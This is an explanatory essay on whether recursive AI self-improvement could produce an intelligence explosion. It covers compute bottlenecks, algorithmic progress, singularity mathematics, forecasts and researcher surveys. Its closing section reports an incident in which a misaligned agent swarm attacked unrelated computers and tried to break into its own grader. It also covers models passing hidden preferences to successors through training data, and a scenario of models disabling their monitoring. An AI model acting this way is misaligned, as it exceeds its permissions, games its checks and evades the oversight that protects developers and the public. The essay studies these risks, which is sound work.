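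Better researchers may need fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks. A model or a human expert proposed the experiments, and the same AI coder ran them all on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times (margin of error 1.2 to 4.4) as efficient as the best expert on each task, meaning it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

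The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, so the savings in a real laboratory could be smaller. The models needed less and less computing to match an expert, but their final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no acceleration.

Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. If so, compute would hardly matter until research labour had grown several thousandfold. His estimate is partly a judgement about how fast unlimited AI researchers could work, which nobody can test. In 2025 he gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

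### Algorithms that need scale

Some of the best algorithms help only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period, and those they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. Even with generous estimates for the inventions they couldn't test, the total was less than a hundredfold.

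Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with computing power. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other change was a better rule for dividing extra computing between a larger network and more training text. At the scale of 2023, the two changes together account for about 1,300-fold of the total 3,360-fold gain, or 88 percent on a logarithmic scale.

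If the number of chips stopped growing, a laboratory might find much smaller algorithmic improvements than laboratories have found in the past. It could also overlook good ideas, because an algorithm that helps a lot in a huge training run may help little in a small test. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that a team at the University of Chicago similarly found that the algorithms that help most at scale take the most computing to find and validate.

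The exact figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated to far larger training runs. They also didn't test improvements in training data or anything invented after 2023, including the reasoning models that have since driven much of the progress.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, and give an extreme example of what this could mean. Suppose a model's capability equals

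T × (the smaller of A and T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A any further achieves nothing until the laboratory buys more chips.

But they also suggest that companies found algorithms for large runs because they were planning large runs. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would look for different ones, as universities already do. Some evidence suggests this can work. Cunningham and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress made it 700 times faster to train a model to the level of GPT-2, or about 2.5 times faster each year. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, though much larger than anything Gundlach and colleagues trained. Davidson thinks dependence on scale is a real but probably small obstacle. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence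 for it.

### The slowest step

An engineer who codes faster still has the rest of her job to do, and the same is true of a whole research project. If AI does 90 days of a 100-day project almost instantly, the remaining human work still takes ten days. To finish in one day, the laboratory would have to cut the human part to 1 percent of the original work.

The outcome then depends on how quickly the work that only people can do shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another. In the model, the share that only humans can do falls by a certain percentage each time the technology improves by 1 percent. If the share stops falling, adding more AI researchers eventually achieves very little.

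The work that remains is largely research judgement, such as deciding which problem to work on or which surprising result to pursue. In the spring of 2026, AI agents were still poor at this. In one experiment in *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents that would normally have had three full training runs could instead use two runs' worth of computing on smaller experiments of their choice. Only one did better this way, and Claude Opus 4.6, which used its computing aggressively, did worse.

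More thinking time doesn't necessarily help. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents that try to improve another model by training it further. Versions of these agents that used roughly two to nine times as many tokens did better on easy tasks, but on harder ones they mostly used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task required a different one.

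However, judgement seems to be improving quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Jaffe and Sherburn's result also suggests this, and it covers newer models than *MLS-Bench* does. But their test gave each model a fixed problem, so it couldn't show whether AI can choose a problem worth solving.

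### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a burst of progress that then fades. Cunningham and colleagues explain this with a two-part algorithm. Suppose each part uses 50 hours of computing and AI can improve only the second. When AI doubles the second part's efficiency, the total falls from 100 hours to 75, which makes the whole process a third faster. The next doubling cuts the total to 62.5 hours, a further speedup of 20 percent, and the one after that gives a speedup of 11 percent. However efficient the second part becomes, the whole process never gets more than twice as fast as it was at the start.

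During such a spurt, AI's progress on the part it can improve could accelerate, and an observer might take this for the start of an explosion. But progress would stall unless AI also learned to improve the other part. A spurt can also end because an algorithm has a natural ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

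Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new designs for neural networks. An experiment by METR (2026) on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in fast training, fits this pattern. Human contributors needed very roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each further 1 percent of improvement. An AI agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's results came from a single run, and a better model might have kept improving for longer.

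### Data and hard-to-check tasks

AI could also get better at optimising AI at an accelerating rate while its other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the ability to improve algorithms, from broad capability, the ability to do everything else of economic value. Only narrow capability has to grow for the loop to continue, so each model could be much better than the last at speeding up training but not much better at running a hospital.

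Self-improvement has worked best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A computer can measure training speed within minutes, but it may take years to tell good hospital management from bad. The loop could therefore produce an AI with very uneven abilities, perhaps achieving extraordinary results in mathematics and software but progressing slowly in fields where results are harder to check.

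Some researchers think a shortage of data could slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of internet text and better practice problems for post-training. Filtering is probably a one-time gain, but AI could help make more practice problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an opposing view, that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they already have.

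Forethought answers the data objection in a similar way. Part of software progress is reaching the same capability with less data, so it can accelerate without the supply of data accelerating too. An algorithm that learns from few examples would probably also work outside the data centre where AI invented it, and narrow progress could then become broad quite suddenly. I find this convincing for skills with clear examples to learn from, but less so where experts disagree about what a good example is, because learning faster doesn't resolve the disagreement.

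### Money, chips and power

A company that runs short of chips can buy more with the revenue and investment that better models bring in. If labour and compute are complements, this economic feedback loop could keep the research loop going.

Expanding computing capacity is much slower than the research loop. A laboratory can start using a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it, but new computing capacity requires making chips, putting up a building and connecting it to a power supply, which usually takes years. Investors shorten the wait by paying in advance, and according to Cunningham and colleagues they finance most of what AI companies spend, but they can't make a factory quicker to build. A single company can also outbid its rivals for existing chips, but this doesn't increase the industry's total supply.

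A steady growth rate in the number of chips doesn't by itself cause acceleration. If algorithms become three times as efficient and the number of chips grows 3.3-fold every year, the combination grows about tenfold a year, which is extremely fast but still a constant rate. For chips to contribute to an explosion, their growth rate has to rise. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, treat software as only one of three feedback loops. In the other two, AI designs better chips or speeds up their production.

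Growth in training compute could also slow. It has been four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but spending on compute can't outgrow the whole economy forever. Local opposition is already a problem in the United States, where it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

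The philosopher David Thorstad combined several of these constraints in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), a general argument against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim needs very strong evidence, because growth processes normally slow down, and that its defenders haven't provided it.

His reasons for doubt include ideas becoming harder to find, bottlenecks, and physical limits on computing. He adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In computer chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in playing strength. If that holds generally, even exponential improvement in hardware and software would not make AI exponentially more intelligent.

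Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, the premise that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers noted that a modest gap in ability between Alan Turing and an ordinary person makes a great difference to what they can design. Thorstad replies that this relationship may not hold far beyond the human range.

The argument about chess is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, and a straight line on that scale is exponential growth in the odds. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of the feedback loop is the same whichever scale is used for capability. The outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find,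 which also answers his point about ideas.

Thorstad has a stronger argument about the burden of proof. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, which is more evidence than defenders had when he wrote, but one doubling is far less than sustained acceleration over several orders of magnitude. His case shows that Good was wrong to call the explosion unquestionable. It is a much weaker argument against a shorter burst of progress that takes AI well past human ability before a bottleneck stops it.

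### Experiments on the compute question

Ho and Whitfill think more theory and more statistics on past data will add little, and propose experiments instead. A company could randomly give some researchers more computing power than others and compare how many useful algorithms they find. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a modest scale. A full-scale test would need as much computing power as training a leading model, so very few organisations could run one.

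Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, and replacing some of the people with AI agents to save money. A still cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Managers would find this very hard to answer precisely enough, because the possible answers are so close together. By the formula behind the table above, doubling the researchers on the same chips would make progress 1.33 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.47 times if it is 2.58. With ten times the researchers, the answers are 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6, which are far enough apart to distinguish in an experiment. A company couldn't hire enough people to try this, but it could give some teams ten times as many AI agents.

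In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such experiments among the data they would like AI companies to produce. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a small test outside the companies that varied the chips instead. The coding agent Codex repeated eight research projects on much faster chips, three times each. The average score of its papers went from 4.51 to 4.26, so the faster chips brought no clear benefit, apparently because the agent designed its experiments badly. Agents that design better experiments would have more use for the chips, so compute might be the bottleneck if the test were repeated with newer models.

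## How far past human ability could it go, and would that be a singularity?

AI could go far past human ability, because no known limit on algorithms, computers or physics lies near the human level. A mathematical singularity, in which some broad measure of ability becomes infinite by a certain date, is extremely unlikely. It would require each generation of AI to build the next in less time than the last, with no minimum. A historical singularity, meaning a change past which prediction fails, would require much less improvement, and some forecasters expect that AI capable of causing one will arrive in 2027 or 2028.

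### Three ways to pass human intelligence

An AI can surpass people in one field or in nearly all fields, or it can achieve more than all of humanity working together. Chess programs passed the best human players decades ago. Lifland and colleagues use "top-expert-dominating AI" to mean a system that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI more capable than large organisations of people, which comes closer to surpassing humanity as a whole.

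An accelerating loop would probably make AI superhuman at AI research first, especially at the parts with quick automatic tests, because the loop depends on those skills. Forecasters disagree about how soon other skills would follow. Lifland and colleagues treat broad superiority as one more milestone that faster AI research would reach. People who expect slow progress often doubt this step, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, because they think AI will need data from medicine, business and other fields that an AI laboratory can't collect quickly. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast doesn't help settle this dispute, since it concerns only the automation of AI research.

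AI might outdo all the people in one field combined before it is good at most other fields, because companies can run so many copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplied together, these come to about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. After a decade at that rate, a company could run ten billion copies of today's models for each copy it runs now, or more than one for every person alive. The estimate assumes that all three trends last ten years and that the extra computing goes to running today's models, but much of it would probably go to larger models and research. Extra copies may also help little with a job that no single copy can do.

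### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The idea of a mathematical singularity comes from models in which progress speeds up smoothly. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to human knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computers get exponentially faster, as they did for decades. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then in the model their speed reaches infinity by the time human researchers would have made them only 2.7 times as fast.

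In the Jones model's growth equation, A, the measure of AI, similarly reaches infinity in finite time whenever its exponent is even slightly above 1, as Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Otherwise, growth is exponential or slower.

Ord shows that this sharp division comes from the choice of equation. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each of them is a little more productive when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Total progress is then proportional to

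A × log(A)

and A grows faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, it could start at 2 and square itself every year, going to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion. Each doubling takes less time than the one before. The first takes 12 months, the second 7 and the third 5. But the doublings shorten so slowly that their total length has no limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many of them have happened.

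Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity", thought this kind of growth was more plausible than growth that reaches infinity. According to Ord, Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

By itself, A × log(A) would be a curiosity, because growth could easily fall below it if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work. Ord's more important argument is that real feedback loops move in steps, which makes growth like A × log(A) much more likely.

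### Generation time

A new model can't help build its successor until a company has trained it, tested it and put it to work. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. Smooth equations leave it out, because in them every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next.

If every generation takes the same amount of time, a singularity is impossible however large the improvements are. At six months per generation, there are only 20 generations in ten years. Each one makes a finite improvement to a finite starting point, so the result may be enormous but is still finite. An equation such as progress proportional to A², which reaches infinity in finite time if improvement is continuous, produces growth much like the repeated squaring above when improvement happens in steps of fixed length.

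To reach infinity by some date, the loop has to complete infinitely many generations before then, so their lengths must shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. This table gives examples that all start with a 12-month generation.

| Length of successive generations, in months | Total time for infinitely many |
|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, ... | No limit |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, ... (12 divided by n) | No limit |
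| 12, 3, 1.3, 0.75, ... (12 divided by n²) | 19.7 months |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5, ... (half the one before) | 24 months |

In the second row, the thousandth generation would take about nine hours, and the first thousand together would take seven and a half years. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the loop fails the requirement that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

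The improvements also have to add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. This is much easier to meet mathematically, since adding 1 to A in every generation is enough. The shrinking gains in Chalmers's counterexample would fail it because their total is finite.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the loop meets both conditions. If generations get shorter as in the second row, there is no singularity, even if every improvement is astronomically larger than the last. If they get shorter as in the third row, an improvement of 1 per generation is enough to produce a singularity.

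The doubling time depends on both the generation time and how much each generation improves. If every generation takes a year but the improvements grow from twofold to fourfold to sixteenfold, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. A graph of these doubling times would seem to approach a singularity, although a loop with one-year generations can't have one.

### Solomonoff's four years

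The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of a loop whose generations do get shorter fast enough. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) put the arrival of self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. Ord uses Solomonoff's model of what might follow.

Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people do the research. AI researchers running on those computers then take over. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. After that they think four times as fast, and the next takes six months. The total time is

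24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + ... = 48 months

and after four years computers would be infinitely fast.

Now suppose every generation must take at least a month, perhaps because factories need that long to make the new chips. Even that would be extremely fast for making chips. The first five doublings still happen on schedule, but the sixth takes a month instead of about three weeks.

| Doubling | Finished, with no minimum | Finished, with a one-month minimum | Computer speed |
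|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 2 times |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 47.25 | 47.5 | 64 |
| 7 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 128 |
| 17 | Just under 48 | 58.5 | 131,072 |

From month 46.5 onwards, speed doubles every month, which is about 4,100-fold growth a year, compared with 1.4-fold a year at the start. This growth is exponential, so there is no longer a singularity, but anyone living through it would still find the change astonishing.

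Some minimum doubling time seems unavoidable. Without one, the fortieth doubling in Solomonoff's example would take about a tenth of a millisecond, during which the AI researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers. The example also requires that each doubling take no more research than the last, whereas chipmakers have needed ever more researchers and money to keep doubling chip density.

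Improving the software avoids the wait for factories, but each generation still takes time. Ord notes that an AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a new technology for making chips can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what determines an AI's ability, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. In the experiments where models improved only their own scaffolds, the gains shrank by more than half each round, which supports his view.

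An AI could also shorten the training of its successor. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a series of models in which each generation trains slightly faster than the last. They didn't suggest this could go on forever. A training run has to perform some calculations one after another, and a company has to test the new model before relying on it.

### When a measure becomes infinite

Some measures of AI could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. One is the average number of tasks a system completes between failures. A system that succeeds 90 percent of the time fails about once in 10 tasks, and one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time fails about once in 1,000. If a system's accuracy reached exactly 100 percent on a certain day, this average would become infinite that day, but only because the system had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

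Ord compares this with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from his coordinates and that nothing actually becomes infinite there.

METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, is the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. But an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test. A model could reach it and still learn slowly from experience or lack originality. METR's tasks also take people at most 16 hours, so the current test can't measure a horizon much longer than that.

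Forecasters have had trouble with the time horizon for the same reason. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used it to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They came to doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to that point. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would bend upwards, which could greatly change the predicted date. The three forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

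Whether progress is "faster than exponential" also depends on the scale. If one measure of AI grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, and often neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence. But switching between the two doesn't change whether progress reaches infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same time.

Even if algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, ability might not rise with it. Unlimited efficiency would amount to unlimited computing power, but today's training methods might still not produce a good novelist or diplomat, because no automatic test can score their work. An AI could therefore go through an efficiency singularity and still be worse than people at some things. Ord thinks the field still lacks a good model of an explosion in intelligence itself.

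### Where the ceilings are

Ord lists several ceilings that progress could hit long before infinity:

- **Data.** The AI may lack information on skills that people rarely write down, or on the particular circumstances of a job.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design that nobody has found.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may still fall well short of what physics allows.
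- **Energy and materials.** The solar system has one star, and an AI that needed the resources of others would wait a very long time for them.
- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn about the world. It couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, and it would lose a chess game against a strong opponent if it started with only its king.

An AI could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the system that started the process, or because its design had become too complicated to improve. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

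Most of these limits don't depend on human ability. There is no reason to expect the best possible chip or algorithm to merely match a brain whose evolution was constrained by food, childbirth and slow neurons. AI has already surpassed the best human players in chess and Go, which people had practised for centuries.

Data is the exception, because most training data comes from people. In a field with no reliable way to tell a brilliant answer from a good one, a model that learns from human examples might stay close to the level of the best examples. This could keep AI near human level in some kinds of work for years after it has far surpassed people in mathematics. The limit would be weaker for an AI that could run its own experiments or learn from the results of its decisions.

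AI could far exceed human ability without having unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues, who think progress well beyond the human level is possible, say that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. Some problems may be impossible to solve, and others may need decades of experiments or construction, however good the plan is.

### From human speed to a plateau

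Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling to describe how an intelligence explosion might go. He assumes each generation improves on the last by about the same percentage, which is plausible but far from certain.

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential |
| 1 | AI does more and more of it, and generations get shorter | Faster than exponential |
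| 2 | Generations are as short as they can get | Exponential, but much faster than in phase 0 |
| 3 | AI approaches a ceiling | Slows down and levels off |

In this scenario, only phase 1 resembles the runaway growth of the singularity models, and that phase ends when generations can't get any shorter. Most of the rise could still come later, in phase 2. If AI research settled at ten times its human speed, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Every line on the graph would stay finite, but this could still be a singularity in the historical sense, because governments and companies would have a few months to adapt to changes that once took years.

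Measurements from phase 1 can't show how high the curve will go. Suppose a measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, after a year the measure would be about 310 times its starting value, but it would never become infinite. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity. A result above 1 in the test by Cunningham and colleagues would be good evidence that progress was accelerating at the time, but weaker evidence about the next phase. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on automatically checked tasks.

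### When forecasters expect it

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028, a range that covers their individual views. They expect a superhuman AI researcher to come first, meaning AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They estimated the date of this earlier milestone in several ways, all of which assume that nobody deliberately slows progress.

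| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run their full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement at a constant pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
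| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives a later date if it must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Most of the simpler methods leave out the effect of further automation on the pace of progress, so their dates could be too late. The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on evidence from one company, much of it METR's estimate or staff reports. If Anthropic's speed-up is smaller than METR thinks, or comes mostly from extra chips, most of these dates move later together.

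The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario "AI 2027", a figure they later revised to 75 percent. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, the group estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but forecasts that move this much can't be precise to within a few months.

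Others have moved in the same direction, though usually less far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 doubted that human-level AI was close, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still argues that today's models are less useful at work because they can't learn as people do.

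Tadepalli thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely, and most of his arguments concern how much AI has sped up research. He finds a bottleneck between AI research and other fields plausible, but takes no firm position on it. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing, to use the company's latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The total benefit of AI must be larger, because the survey leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold or twelvefold speed-up unless Anthropic is far ahead of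 OpenAI.

He also argues that if AI research assistants already determined which company was ahead, Google DeepMind could not have caught up with its competitors' public models in 2026. This is a fair point about the effect so far, but it is weaker evidence about 2027, because a self-improvement loop that is just becoming strong would have had little time to open a gap between the companies.

### Experts and superforecasters

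Forecasters disagree more about what would follow rapid AI progress than about whether it will happen. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found this in a small study of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions (METR, 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*).

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR measured progress by effective compute, which multiplies the amount of computing by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold gain. For the answer to be "yes", effective compute would have to grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

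| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5 percent | 18 percent |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18 percent | Under 0.5 percent |

Most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters about acceleration disappeared once both groups imagined AI that could do a month of open-ended research better than people. They stayed far apart on extreme effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took rapid progress to mean human-level AI and a transformed economy, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

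These medians are fragile because the study had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The study also took place before the recent speed-up at Anthropic. That speed-up, a doubling over about a year at one company, is well short of the event in the question, but it would probably raise both groups' estimates today.

Recent experience favours the people who expected faster progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. This is a good reason not to dismiss forecasts of rapid progress as hype. But these predictions were mostly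 about what AI would soon be able to do, and their accuracy doesn't show who is right about an intelligence explosion or its economic effects.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, that this will quickly produce AI far better than people at almost everything, and that such AI will transform the world very soon afterwards. Todd's comparison, METR's report and Tadepalli's arguments mostly concern the first claim, while the superforecasters mainly doubted the third.

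### What AI researchers think

AI researchers disagree along similar lines, and their views depend a lot on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth.

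Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Eleven of the 25 researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought the real difficulty was recognising which ideas were good, since a model can easily produce thousands of bad ones.

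Participants explained this divide in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong, and that firm believers often leave academia to join the companies. One student said academics who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots. More sceptical participants said companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, likewise argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every concern, and recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected.

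The interviews can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts. Those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than most.

The participants' answers about what would change their minds may prove more useful than their opinions. Several named progress in coding, including AI that could work alone on a 40-hour task. Others mentioned the discovery of new algorithms, or AI that made researchers ten times as productive. AI has since discovered new algorithms, and Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up in October 2026. However, the OpenAI survey suggests that researchers give much lower figures when asked what they would give up for it.

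## What dangers would a fast loop bring, and how are they being handled?

A fast loop would give people less time to find and fix problems before a more capable AI arrived. Most of the dangers also exist without self-improvement, but speed makes them harder to handle. AI companies have set thresholds at which they plan extra precautions, and Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had reached one of its own. The United States has no law that limits how fast AI may improve, although members of Congress have proposed several.

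### How speed adds to the danger

Safety research and legislation take time. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, then in the 18 months a law takes to come into force, AI will advance as much as it previously would have in three years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that unchecked self-improvement could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI.

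A fixed model would give researchers and legislators time to catch up, but it could still do serious harm. Amodei was alarmed by a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with its task and tried to break into the program that graded its work. The agents were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers did not intend. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm would not have to improve itself, but faster progress would leave people less time to prepare for it.

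A misaligned model could also corrupt its successors if it wrote their training code, produced their training data or graded their answers. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed how hard this could be to notice. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before this training. Nobody could have detected the preference by reading the lists. The effect generally required both models to start from the same weights, so it might not carry over to a successor trained from scratch, but a model that wrote the training code would have other ways to influence its successor.

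A model with fixed weights can also corrupt its successors if a company uses it to build other models, but this risk doesn't arise if the model only sorts the company's email.

Rapid progress could also deprive researchers of weaker models to learn from. Suppose models start trying to disable their monitoring six index points before they can succeed. If scores rise by one point a month and a company finishes a new model every four months, each model scores four points higher than the last. At least one will show the warning sign while still too weak to succeed. If scores rise twice as fast, each model gains eight points, and the company could go straight from a model with no warning sign to one that can disable its monitoring. A company could make an equally large jump without self-improvement by training a much bigger model. If it then kept that model fixed and contained, researchers could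 study it for as long as they needed.

Finally, a short lead could become decisive. If AI research became ten times as fast, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. It might use that lead to break into other countries' computers or dominate whole industries before anyone else had comparable AI. This prospect gives every company a reason to cut safety work to stay ahead. A powerful fixed model also gives its owner an advantage, but competitors can catch up because the model doesn't improve.

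### Reasons to worry less

AI can also speed up safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is already plausible in computer security, where AI finds flaws that people can fix.

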